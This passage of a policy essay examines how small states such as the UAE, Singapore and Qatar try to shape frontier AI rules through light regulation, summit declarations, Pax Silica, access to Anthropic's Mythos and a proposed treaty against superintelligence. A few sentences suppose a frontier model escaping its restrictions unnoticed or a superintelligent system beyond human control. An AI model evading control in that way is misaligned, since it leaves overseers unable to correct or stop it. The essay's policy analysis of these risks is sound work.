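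Supporters of light rules reply that such rules are easier to correct. AI changes faster than most parliaments can legislate, so a law written for chatbots in 2023 might have been of little use for agents in 2026. Brazil's bill has been in its legislature for more than three years, while a ministry can rewrite guidance in weeks. Guidance can also have real force, as the UAE central bank's does. An expert interviewed by Schwab and colleagues said that companies in Japan understand ministry guidance to mean "obey".

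Arizona's experience partly supports this view. Ducey suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash, without waiting for a new law. But he could act quickly because the crash was public knowledge. A government with a frontier model running in a local data centre might never learn that the model had escaped its restrictions. The dataset contains no UAE provision on reporting serious AI incidents, and Singapore has not decided which incidents are serious enough to report. Some mistakes also cannot be corrected, such as publishing a dangerous model's weights.

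A small state could keep most of its rules light and still require developers to report incidents. The requirement could include near misses, which none of the twenty jurisdictions makes developers report by law. Developers would have little reason to leave over such a rule. If, hypothetically, reporting cost $2 million a year and moving cost $60 million, a developer would need 30 years to recover the cost of moving.

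## International declarations and agreements

An international agreement could commit neighbouring states to the same rules, which would ease a small state's fear of losing data centres to a neighbour with weaker ones. The UAE and Singapore have signed most of the major declarations on AI since 2023, and Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kazakhstan have signed some of them. But none of these declarations imposes a legal duty on frontier developers, and it is hard to trace any passage in them to one of the five states.

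### How a state shapes an agreement

A state can influence an agreement at six stages:

- Setting the agenda. Someone has to decide that a meeting will discuss loss of control as well as economic growth.
- Hosting. The host chooses the date and the guests, usually chairs the meeting, and can decide which subjects get the most time.
- Drafting. Most delegations only propose changes to a text that somebody else wrote, so whoever writes the first version has a large advantage.
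- Brokering. When two delegations disagree, a third can suggest wording that both will accept. Small states are often good at this because the larger ones see them as less of a threat.
- Signing. Each signature makes a text look more legitimate, but a state that only signs has mostly accepted what others wrote.
- Carrying out. The government passes the law, pays for the research or shares the information it promised.

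Singapore has long brokered international negotiations on subjects other than AI. Its diplomats Rena Lee and Burhan Gafoor respectively presided over the talks that produced the 2023 treaty on the high seas and chaired the UN's negotiations on cybersecurity from 2021 to 2025. It has hosted two scientific exchanges on AI. The other four states have mostly signed declarations and agreements on AI rather than brokering them.

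The table compares the main texts. None of them is a treaty.

| Text | Signatories among the five | Subject | Main promises | Force and verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Saudi Arabia, Singapore, UAE | Risks of frontier AI | Identify risks together and develop policies | Non-binding; no checks |
| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | No states; two Emirati organisations | Severe risks from frontier models | Publish a safety framework; hold back a model that is too dangerous | Voluntary; outsiders can read the frameworks |
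| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Kazakhstan, Singapore, UAE | Open, inclusive and ethical AI | Broad priorities | Non-binding; no checks |
| UN resolution, August 2025 | All five, as UN members | Science and dialogue on AI | Create a scientific panel and a regular meeting | Sets up the two bodies but does not bind national policy |
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | Kazakhstan, Qatar, Singapore, UAE | AI supply chains | Cooperate on investment, infrastructure and security | Non-binding; no checks |
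| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | Singapore and the UAE, among others | Access to AI and its benefits | Broad priorities | Non-binding; no checks |
| AI Opportunity statement, June 2026 | Kazakhstan, Qatar, UAE; reportedly Singapore | Growth and investment | Support regulation that favours innovation | Non-binding; no checks |
| French-led children's charter, November 2026 | At least the UAE | Children's safety | Make AI safer for children | A pledge |
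| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Qatar, Singapore, UAE | Theft and unauthorised transfer of technology | Identify and protect sensitive assets | No published checks; five working groups proposed |

### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI summit, which focused on frontier AI, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". A smaller group of governments also agreed with the leading developers on a plan for testing new models. This group included Singapore but not the UAE or Saudi Arabia.

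The division was similar in Seoul in May 2024. Singapore's leader joined the leaders of nine other countries and the EU in the main declaration, while the UAE and Saudi Arabia signed a broader ministerial statement. Its signatories promised to work towards shared thresholds for severe risk, due by the next summit.

The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports that 58 countries signed a declaration on open, inclusive and ethical AI at the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain did not. Both endorsed the declaration at India's summit in New Delhi a year later, along with nearly 90 countries and international organisations in total. That declaration was mainly about access, skills and economic benefits.

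The series therefore gained signatories as it moved away from severe risks. This is awkward for a small state that wants a strong text with many signatories, especially if it needs the United States to sign, since most frontier developers are American.

Several developers also promised in New Delhi to improve their testing in more languages. Singapore had been working on multilingual testing for more than two years, and its joint tests had shown why it mattered. But Singapore cannot claim much of the credit for the promise, because India has many languages and had obvious reasons to ask for it anyway.

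Switzerland is to host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, and the UAE is due to follow in 2028. The UAE would be the first of the five states to host a summit in the series. Hosting would give it more influence over the agenda and the first draft than it has had over any earlier summit text.

### What two Emirati organisations promised in Seoul

Sixteen organisations signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and four more joined later. Two of the first sixteen, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (which makes the Falcon models), were Emirati. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain what the organisation would do as a model approached them. Signatories also promised not to develop or release a model if no safeguard could reduce the risk enough.

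This is the strongest promise in the table, because it concerns what developers build and release. Its weakness is that each organisation sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them.

G42 published its framework in February 2025, on time. The framework has thresholds for help with biological weapons and for cyberattacks, and its safeguards get stricter as models become more capable. The Technology Innovation Institute does not appear to have published one, nearly two years after the deadline. In 2025 METR compared the frameworks of twelve companies, including G42 but not the institute.

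G42 published a framework even though its models, like Falcon, are well behind the frontier. This weakens any argument the institute could make that it is exempt because the commitments cover only frontier models.

It is hard to tell whether the framework has affected what G42 does. Seven months after its publication, G42 and MBZUAI released K2 Think despite its weak safety scores. The release did not necessarily violate the framework, since the tests measured how well the model's safeguards worked, while the framework's thresholds concern dangerous abilities. However, G42 is not known to have published a comparison of K2 Think with those thresholds, which would have been an easy way to show it was using them.

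### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a US State Department initiative to secure the minerals, energy, chips and data centres that AI depends on, and to rely less on China for them. Singapore and six other countries signed its founding declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025. Qatar signed on 12 January 2026, and the UAE later that month. By August the declaration had 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF.

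*The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), published by Australia's Department of Industry, mentions frontier models once, in a list of technologies on which the signatories want to work together. It calls trustworthy systems "essential" but contains nothing about testing them, reporting accidents or keeping control of them. It mostly describes what the signatories "encourage", "seek" and "intend". *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, describes the declaration as a political signal that adds no new semiconductor policy.

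The signal may still be valuable to a small state. Elcano distinguishes between allies, which help build the supply chain, and clients, which only buy from it, and expects allies to get priority in a crisis. It thinks Washington included the UAE for the money in its sovereign funds and Singapore for its financial and logistics services. *Qatar and the United States Sign the “Pax Silica” Declaration* (2026), from Qatar's Ministry of Commerce and Industry, presents joining as a step towards becoming a technology hub. Qatar's stated aims include stronger cybersecurity, but not safer frontier models.

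The declaration also offers trusted partners access to the "full stack" of AI technology, although the signatories only "endeavor" to provide it. Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted in March that Pax Silica had no licensing requirements yet. The offer proved limited in June, when the United States temporarily banned foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models and made no exception for citizens of Pax Silica countries. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* quotes a State Department representative who saw no contradiction between American dominance and protecting critical technologies, and said the coalition was "built exactly on that understanding".

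### The statement on AI opportunity

In the same month, 35 countries signed a separate *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* at a Pax Silica summit in Washington. The text, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has three priorities: regulation that encourages innovation, cooperation on energy and supply chains, and more private investment. The signatories also want to expand access to computing power and explore exporting AI technology together.

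Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs Pax Silica, told the summit that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation.

That summary fairly describes the statement's intention, but the wording leaves governments more freedom. The statement does not mention strict regulation, and it supports "secure and trusted" AI, so Singapore or Kazakhstan could make safety tests compulsory without clearly breaching it. A signature would probably matter more in arguments within a government, because an economy ministry that opposed compulsory tests could cite it.

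Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the statement, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the AI Opportunity Partnership*. The UAE sent a minister of state, Saeed Al Hajeri. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* (2026) lists Omran Sharaf, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and MGX among his delegation, but not the AI minister, Omar Al Olama. The delegation included companies that buy chips and invest in developers, so the UAE could easily have raised safety conditions, but the ministry's account is about investment, innovation and trust.

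Saudi Arabia apparently signed neither the Pax Silica Declaration nor the June statement, which fits its effort to stay independent of both superpowers.

### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten Pax Silica countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, a more specific text about protecting technology. The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) reports that the UAE signed, and Qatar and Singapore also signed.

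Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), an agency report based on the State Department's announcement, says the countries agree to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. Sensitive technologies include software, knowledge, materials and manufacturing capabilities that would give a hostile government or group a serious military, intelligence or economic advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks and communications systems. The declaration calls for stronger enforcement of national policies that keep outsiders from accessing either.

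The signatories proposed five working groups, on pro-innovation policy, the use of AI in important industries, supply chains, secure hubs for trade, and the security and resilience of "super intelligence", the declaration's term for advanced AI.

This declaration is the most relevant of the American-led texts to frontier AI safety. A frontier model's weights would presumably count as a sensitive technology, so protecting them better at Stargate UAE would reduce the risk that someone steals a dangerous model. But the declaration would do little about a developer that loses control of its own model.

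It may also change little in Singapore. The reported duty is to enforce national policies, and Singapore could argue that it already does so through its prosecutions in the server fraud case.

Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) notes that the declaration leaves open how governments will carry it out and how the public can judge the results. In March, the State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. The money is meant for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains, so it is unlikely to fund model testing.

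InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were also expected to sign the agreement the following week. The EU had already signed the original Pax Silica Declaration in June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). The EU has the strictest rules on frontier models of any jurisdiction, so joining Pax Silica evidently does not require a government to give up regulation.

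### The French-led charter on children

On 10 November, five days before it signed in San Francisco, the UAE joined a very different group, the dozens of countries that signed a charter on making AI safer for children at the Paris Peace Forum. The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026) reports the signing, and Élysée published the text as *Charte d’engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (2026).

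The charter came from a coalition that began work four months earlier. France, Spain and Kenya chaired the coalition's launch alongside a UN meeting in Geneva in July, with 18 states and several UN agencies, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *Launch of the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection* (2026). The day before the charter, France also published the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which is about making advanced AI in general safe, secure and widely available.

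Protecting children is mostly separate from frontier AI safety. A chatbot that encourages self-harm is dangerous for a child even if it could never help anyone build a weapon. But testing could serve both. Speakers in Paris argued that children should never be exposed to untested models. Because children use the same general-purpose chatbots as adults, a government that took this argument literally would have to require tests before release, and it could include tests for severe risks.

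Nothing suggests that the UAE plans to do so. The subject appeals to governments partly because almost nobody opposes it, and signing is unlikely to offend Washington or a developer.

### The United Nations and the Forum of Small States

Small states are formally strongest in the UN General Assembly, where every member has one vote. Singapore helped found the Forum of Small States there in 1992. The forum now has 108 members, more than half of the UN, so they could pass a resolution if they all voted together. But it is an informal group for exchanging views, and its members disagree about many things.

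Singapore compiled IMDA's *AI Playbook for Small States* (2024) with Rwanda through the forum's digital branch. When Singapore asked members what they found difficult about AI, the four main problems they named were money, small domestic markets, access to data, and a shortage of experts. The playbook collects examples of how governments have dealt with such problems. Estonia, for instance, trains a tenth of its public employees each year. Its acknowledgements list 24 countries, from Bhutan to Zambia.

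Most of the playbook is about using AI, though one of its four chapters covers trust, and members also asked for help comparing approaches to regulation. IMDA hopes that small states can "amplify our collective voice" internationally, but the playbook contains no common demand for them to make of frontier developers. It is probably more useful to an official in Fiji writing a national AI strategy than to anyone trying to change a model.

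The UN's scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance are more directly relevant to frontier safety. The General Assembly created both in August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity and write an annual report on the evidence about AI. The report may inform policy but not prescribe it, and it excludes military AI. At the dialogue, governments discuss AI and the chairs then summarise the discussion. The dialogue held its first full session in Geneva in July 2026.

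Neither body can inspect a data centre or demand information from a developer. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the panel's members, which further limits both bodies' power. Still, the panel could be valuable to governments that can't afford to assess frontier models themselves. It could also report on a danger that an American or Chinese institute might be under pressure to play down.

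### Whether a small state has changed a text

The clearest evidence that a small state influenced an agreement would be an early draft without a particular provision, a record of the state asking for it, and a final text that included it. In a similar case on climate change, small island states campaigned for years to limit warming to 1.5°C, and the 2015 Paris Agreement included that limit as a goal. No comparable case is known for the UAE, Singapore, Saudi Arabia, Qatar or Kazakhstan on AI.

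Costa Rica has a stronger claim to have contributed than any of them. The Costa Rican and Spanish ambassadors to the UN led the negotiations on the resolution that created the panel and the dialogue. They wrote the drafts, heard objections and proposed compromises, so a country of about five million people helped decide how both bodies work. Two other small states, Estonia and El Salvador, provided the chairs of the first dialogue. However, governments had already agreed in 2024 to create both bodies, and negotiators in this role are supposed to serve all members rather than promote a national view.

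Middle East AI News claims in *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) that the UAE worked hard to influence Pax Silica and helped shape its rules, but does not identify a passage that changed. The UAE signed the December declaration a month after the first seven countries published it, so its signature did not alter that text.

The UAE's most specific proposal came in February 2026, when the company G42 offered its chip-tracking system as a model for other Pax Silica countries. Published accounts of the San Francisco Declaration do not mention the proposal, but the working group on security could still adopt it. Adoption would give the UAE real influence over how governments carry out an agreement, though it would mainly serve Washington's aim of keeping chips from China.

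Singapore may have changed the wording of declarations in private, as skilled brokers often do. Its officials attended the important meetings at Bletchley and Seoul, and diplomats rarely publish their amendments. Outsiders therefore can't rule out that Singapore had an effect, but they have no good reason to assume it was large.

### Bridging or keeping every option open

In November 2026 the UAE signed two texts, one on protecting children from AI and the other on securing AI technology against rivals. Singapore supports work on loss of control over AI, but it also belongs to a coalition whose founder wants governments to restrict AI less.

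On the favourable view, these states can talk to safety researchers, American officials and Chinese companies, and can carry ideas between groups that do not meet. Signing several texts is not hypocritical on this view, because the wording of the texts is compatible and a country can want both fast growth and tested models.

Sceptics argue that small states sign whatever is on offer because they give up little by doing so. Signing a safety text improves a country's reputation, and signing an American text may help it get chips and investment. G42 received its exemption from chip licences two weeks after the June summit, though there is no evidence that the signature led to it.

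Keeping options open is sensible and common for small states. 张 (2026), in *《旧金山宣言》挡不住AI开放合作的大势*, a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, cites a September report by the American think tank CSIS, which found that many middle powers take part in several AI governance schemes without choosing sides. The newspaper has an obvious interest in this finding because it was attacking the San Francisco Declaration as an exclusive club against China, but the finding fits the behaviour of Singapore and, at least on questions other than chips, the UAE.

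A state that acts as a bridge between other countries should be able to show results. Singapore has some, because its exchanges have produced shared research priorities with both American and Chinese contributors. It could do more by asking the new Pax Silica group on security to use Singapore's methods for testing agents. The UAE has less to show. *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026), an editorial published in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National three days after the San Francisco signing, called for a multinational approach to regulation. The government has not since proposed binding rules on frontier models.

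The UAE could start with the Technology Innovation Institute. Abu Dhabi's government owns the institute and could tell it to publish the framework it promised in Seoul. If the institute still has not published it when the UAE hosts the 2028 summit, Emirati ministers will find it hard to ask OpenAI or Anthropic for stronger commitments.

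## Bargaining power, alone and in coalition

When the UAE hosts the 2028 summit, its ministers can ask OpenAI or Anthropic for anything, but whether the companies agree will depend partly on what the UAE could withhold from them. Threatening to withhold something works only if the other side needs it, cannot replace it soon, and believes the threat.

A state can lose leverage by using it, because the country it puts pressure on may find a replacement for what is withheld. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chemicals that South Korean companies used to make chips. South Korea responded by building up its own producers, according to *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026).

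The same conditions apply to what the Gulf states and Singapore can offer a frontier developer:

| Asset | Does the developer need it? | Can it find a replacement soon? | Is the threat credible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf power and land | Yes, while electricity is scarce | Mostly, in the United States and elsewhere | Barely; a shutdown hurts the host first |
| Gulf and Singaporean capital | OpenAI does; Anthropic needs it much less since its listing | Yes in a good market, not in a bad one | Yes; a fund can simply skip the next round |
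| Singapore's role as a meeting place | It is useful but not essential | Yes, in Switzerland for example | Barely; Singapore would damage the role by using it as a threat |
| Customers in the five states | A little | Yes, by selling elsewhere | Barely; local companies and agencies rely on the models |

Capital comes out best, at least when a developer has trouble raising money, as OpenAI did in the autumn of 2026.

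The Iran war has made Gulf land and power easier to replace. Before the war, the UAE took about 22 months to connect a 100-megawatt data centre, slightly less than the usual two years in the United States, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). Its wartime calculation assumes a six-month delay, 10% higher construction costs (excluding computing equipment) and annual insurance at 0.5% of the investment. On those assumptions, a data centre in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States.

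The five states' customers matter even less. If AI spending were proportional to GDP, a developer that stopped selling in the UAE would lose about 0.5% of its sales. It would lose roughly 18% by leaving the European Union, which helps explain why developers pay attention to European rules.

### What the United States can withhold

The US government has stronger threats to make against the same states:

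| What Washington can withhold | Who needs it most? | Can they find a replacement soon? | Is the threat credible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | The UAE and Saudi Arabia | No; Chinese chips are weaker, and buying them would cost American trust | Yes; Gulf buyers waited months for licences in 2025 |
| Military protection and weapons | The UAE, Qatar and Saudi Arabia | No | Partly; American forces also need Gulf bases |
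| The strongest AI models | All five, especially for cybersecurity and research | Partly; open-weight models are some months behind | Yes; Washington did this in June 2026 |

Washington can also combine these threats. According to BIS, the July 2026 rule that exempted G42 from chip licences also lifted restrictions on support for the UAE's drone programmes and made some military equipment available without a licence. Washington could withdraw all these benefits together.

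The rule gave Abu Dhabi more bargaining power. Washington can no longer slow deliveries to G42 just by delaying a decision on an application. It would have to revoke the exemption or let it lapse in April 2027, and the chips already in Abu Dhabi would keep working. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) stresses that only approved entities can get the chips, so Just Security's description of Abu Dhabi's access to American AI technology as nearly unfettered is a little too strong. Just Security also sees no new Emirati security commitment in return for that access.

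### The contest over Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos models can find and exploit previously unknown software flaws. In April 2026 the company gave about 50 organisations an early version so they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Britain's AI Security Institute also got access and published an evaluation. Singapore's government did not have access, and in May its senior minister of state, Tan Kiat How, knew of no local bank that did, according to Tech Wire Asia.

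Access then changed several times within a month:

- On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In the same period it offered access to the EU.
- On 12 June the US government barred foreigners from using Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Anthropic faced financial and civil penalties if it did not comply. The EU lost its offer within days.
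- On 26 June Anthropic could again supply Mythos to selected American organisations. Albergotti and Smith (2026), in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, reported that a new OpenAI model had a limited release the same day.
- On 30 June Washington lifted the order. Fable 5 returned for users worldwide, and Anthropic began working with the government to give Mythos to more foreign partners.

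The order put pressure on allies, but it also hurt the United States. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. Washington could repeat the threat with less harm at home if developers found a reliable way to identify foreigners.

No foreign government is known to have regained access by bargaining. The UAE's assistant foreign minister, Omran Sharaf, did ask for a say in future decisions, one of the few known cases of an Emirati official seeking a role in controlling frontier models. In Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), he argues that trusted partners should take part in the process and apply similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed". He made the request after the order had ended, and the US Commerce Department kept the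 power to withdraw access again.

Singapore was more relaxed. Its digital ministry told Parliament that frontier models help with specific tasks, such as cybersecurity, but that these make up a small proportion of demand. It plans to keep working with several providers (MDDI, 2026). This would protect Singapore if one company failed or raised its prices, but it would help less against the US government, which can restrict all the American providers at once. OpenAI reportedly limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models that June at the government's request (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026).

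Britain's early access suggests that a good testing institute can be a bargaining asset, because developers can learn something useful about their models from it. But Britain is also a close intelligence partner of the United States, so Singapore might not get the same treatment even with a larger institute. Any one model loses its value as a threat fairly quickly. Anthropic, for example, expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months.

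### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

Two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, have proposed a treaty under which middle powers would form a coalition instead of bargaining one by one. Its members would try to stop everyone, including the United States and China, from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. Some premises of the argument for the treaty are much stronger than others.

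In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), ControlAI's founder, Miotti, argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. This is true as stated, but governments disagree about how likely that outcome is. A finance minister who thinks developers will keep superintelligence under control would see the proposed treaty mostly as a burden.

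The next premise is that middle powers have no good alternative. They cannot win the race or stop it alone. If they side with a superpower, they have to hope that it keeps control of its AI and then respects their sovereignty. The Mythos episode supports this premise, because being an American ally did not protect anyone's access.

Members would then put pressure on non-members by ending exports of AI hardware and software to them and restricting imports of their AI services. The proposal cites the treaties on chemical and nuclear weapons as precedents. How much this would hurt non-members depends on who joins. Brookings notes that American technology companies depend on Europe, Japan and South Korea for chip-making equipment and advanced memory. The UAE, Qatar and Singapore have nothing as hard to replace, although Singapore has chip factories.

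The treaty would also set red lines for AI research, each with a penalty that members agreed in advance. Penalties would rise from tighter export controls to sanctions, embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. All members would act together so that a superpower could not single out one of them for retaliation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence on the grounds that the research was equivalent to an armed attack.

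The threats become less believable as they become more severe. Qatar is unlikely to join an embargo against the country whose troops help defend it, and military action against a nuclear power could cause the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent. A data centre in the Gulf would be an easier target than one in Texas, so a host state outside the treaty might face more danger than the superpower it was helping.

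Finally, the coalition needs a way to check compliance. It would rely on a framework like the one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the research institute MIRI. That agreement would postpone superintelligence until adequate safeguards exist, possibly for decades. MIRI's *Summary* describes how countries that do not trust each other could verify compliance and how they could withdraw in an orderly way. MIRI's draft also allows narrow cyber or military operations if other methods fail. MIRI acknowledges that the agreement would give up some of AI's benefits and create some risk of authoritarian abuse.

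Timing affects every part of the plan. Economic pressure might work while superintelligence seems distant, but a superpower that expected to reach it within a year might accept almost any temporary loss to get there first.

### Who would have to sign

The treaty would take effect once its signatories together had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Until then, no signatory would have to impose the trade restrictions, so a small state could sign early without having to restrict trade alone. It might still face retaliation for signing.

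The world economy is worth about $125 trillion on International Monetary Fund forecasts for 2026, and the United Nations puts the world's population at about 8.3 billion. The treaty therefore needs members with economies worth about $25 trillion and 1.66 billion people. With rounded figures, the five states and some possible partners compare as follows:

| Members | GDP | Share of world GDP | Population | Share of world population |
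|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five states | $3.3 trillion | 2.6% | 75 million | 0.9% |
| The five and the EU | $25 trillion | 20% | 525 million | 6% |
| The five and India | $7.5 trillion | 6% | 1.55 billion | 19% |
| The five, the EU and India | $29.5 trillion | 24% | 2.0 billion | 24% |

The EU and India could pass both thresholds without any of the five. Replacing India would take Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil and Bangladesh together. Replacing the EU would take most of the other large economies, including Japan, Britain, Canada and South Korea. India seems an unlikely founder, since its AI summit was mainly about access and economic benefits and it has joined the American-led Pax Silica.

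A treaty might not work even if enough states sign it. Uppsala University (2026) counts 33 states that have signed the Arms Trade Treaty but never ratified it. Governments would probably hesitate longer before ratifying a treaty that required them to embargo the United States.

The Gulf states would contribute more to a treaty limiting large training runs by closing off places to train models than by adding their GDP to the coalition. If most of the world adopted the limits, a country outside the treaty with a gigawatt of modern chips would be an obvious place to evade them. The UAE's signature would therefore matter a good deal, but only after the larger states had joined.

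### Leicht's objection

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that middle powers cannot steer how the United States and China develop frontier AI. He points to the EU, which has delayed enforcing its AI Act several times. If a rule became seriously burdensome, he argues, a developer could ask the US government for help resisting it. He sees even less hope in the United Nations, because no American government would let other countries decide what AI the United States may build.

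Leicht credits the treaty proposal for being honest about how much force it would take, but objects that it gives members no safe way to back out and offers large rewards for defecting. The UAE's chip exemption suggests what such a reward might look like. If Washington offered another member the same terms for leaving, that member's government would find them hard to refuse.

He also thinks such campaigns do harm. In the United States, opponents already attack AI safety as a European import. In middle powers, governments may stop listening to advisers who want them to use their limited influence on a global mission. He would rather those advisers help their countries defend against AI-assisted crime and terrorism, adjust to economic disruption, and negotiate for reliable access to models.

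One way to get that access is to host data centres in exchange for guaranteed service from the developer. Leicht distinguishes the risks of higher prices, reduced service when computing power is scarce, and a complete cut-off. Several suppliers help with prices, and more domestic computing power helps with shortages. To prepare for a cut-off, he suggests secure national data centres and a somewhat weaker fallback model from a trusted ally, such as France's Mistral.

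The UAE already has much of this. It hosts OpenAI's hardware, its government has contracts with the company, and MGX has invested in a Mistral-anchored data centre near Paris. But a contract with OpenAI does not bind the US government, which could order the company to stop supplying the UAE.

A group of allies could avoid this by building its own frontier model. Leicht told the podcast host Tom Reed that this would cost about $500 billion over four years and need about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips. If they used as much power per chip as the racks planned for Stargate UAE, the chips alone would draw almost 6 gigawatts, more than the planned capacity of the whole Abu Dhabi campus. Leicht expects the United States to resist by withholding chips and the AI coding agents that engineers would need, and he doubts the project will happen. It would also add a competitor to the race,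 which could make frontier AI less safe even if it made the allies more independent.

### How supporters reply

Supporters of a middle-power coalition accept that one middle power can do little alone. At a meeting in Ottawa in June 2026, a policy adviser said that "nothing would happen" if Canada's prime minister called for a pause in AI development. The adviser saw this as a reason to build a coalition, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. Another speaker reported meeting employees of American developers who wanted middle powers to step in because they did not trust their own government. This is second-hand evidence from one unnamed person, so it shows little about what the companies would accept.

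A better reply is that Leicht's alternative, managing deployment well, cannot protect a country if the main danger is a superintelligent system outside human control. Stronger cyber defences in Dubai would help against criminals using AI, but might be useless against such a system.

To discourage defection, supporters suggest imposing heavy penalties on members that leave and having members share the losses from American retaliation. They concede that middle powers would still have to be deeply convinced of the danger. None of the five governments has shown that it is convinced.

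Events in 2026 complicate Leicht's claim that foreign pressure is hopeless because Washington will not accept limits. The US government restricted its own companies' models when it thought they were dangerous, and in May it agreed with China to reopen talks on AI safety. But it acted for its own reasons and no coalition forced it to, so middle powers would probably achieve more by giving Washington convincing evidence of a danger than by threatening an embargo.

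Leicht seems right that the five states cannot coerce a superpower, and his critics are right that good deployment policy does not address loss of control. A smaller request might satisfy both sides. Several governments could jointly ask a developer to let their testers examine a model before release. In return, they could offer faster approval for public contracts, which would make the deal worthwhile without an embargo.

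### Pooling strengths without a ban

Other writers want middle powers to cooperate on more ordinary matters. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) suggests using the existing network of AI safety institutes to share warnings and support rapid response teams. It also argues that countries can bargain better as a bloc, because developers want government customers to trust them and also want to prevent widespread disruption. Singapore is already a member of the network and could take part immediately. The UAE would first need an institute, or at least a team that could test models.

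Brookings recommends that middle powers pool large training runs, computing power, testing and some data, while each country controls its own applications. The group would focus on areas such as hospitals and power grids, where it matters who operates a system and under whose law. Binding agreements to buy from one another would give their companies customers. Brookings estimates the cost at several hundred billion dollars, compared with tens of billions available from the most likely European and national sources. Gulf funds could help fill the gap, and would have more influence over a new project that needed their money than over OpenAI.

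Liu, writing for Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, prefers small coalitions whose members hold different parts of the supply chain. French, Israeli, American and Swedish companies, for instance, each have a speciality in the supply of light-based components for AI chips. When all members depend on one another, none can easily bully the rest. Such a coalition is harder for the Gulf states to form because they offer much the same things: power, land and money. The Atlantic Council finds little formal coordination among them.

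Pooling would make these countries less dependent, but it would not necessarily lead them to ask for safer models. Chatham House's proposal is most clearly connected to safety because it starts with sharing information about dangers. Brookings' plan could affect frontier AI indirectly if its members also agreed on tests that any model must pass before a hospital or power company could buy it.

Washington might object even to these modest plans. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August 2026, warning that countries cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The letter's immediate target was China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Kazakhstan, a Pax Silica member, had joined. It is unclear whether the department sent the letter, but its wording could also cover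 a coalition with no ties to China.

### What the UAE, Qatar and Singapore would gain or lose

A state's decision to join a restrictive coalition like the proposed treaty depends on how much its signature would raise the treaty's chance of success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that joining costs a state a tenth of one year's GDP and that a successful treaty would prevent a disaster. Without the treaty, the disaster has a 10% chance of happening and would cost the state 50 years' GDP. The expected loss is five years' GDP, so joining is worthwhile only if the state's signature raises the treaty's chance of success by more than 2 percentage points. If the chance of disaster were 1%, the signature would have to add more than 20 points.

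The UAE has 0.5% of world GDP, so its signature on the treaty would rarely make much difference alone. It could matter more if it led other Gulf states to sign or closed off an important place to train models outside the treaty. The UAE would also have the most to lose. It could lose its chip exemption and American military support, and Stargate might be left unfinished and empty. MGX's stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would fall in value if the treaty halted those companies' most ambitious work.

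Qatar has a smaller AI industry to lose but depends even more on American protection. It would risk that protection for a vote in a coalition to which it would bring less than 0.2% of the world's GDP.

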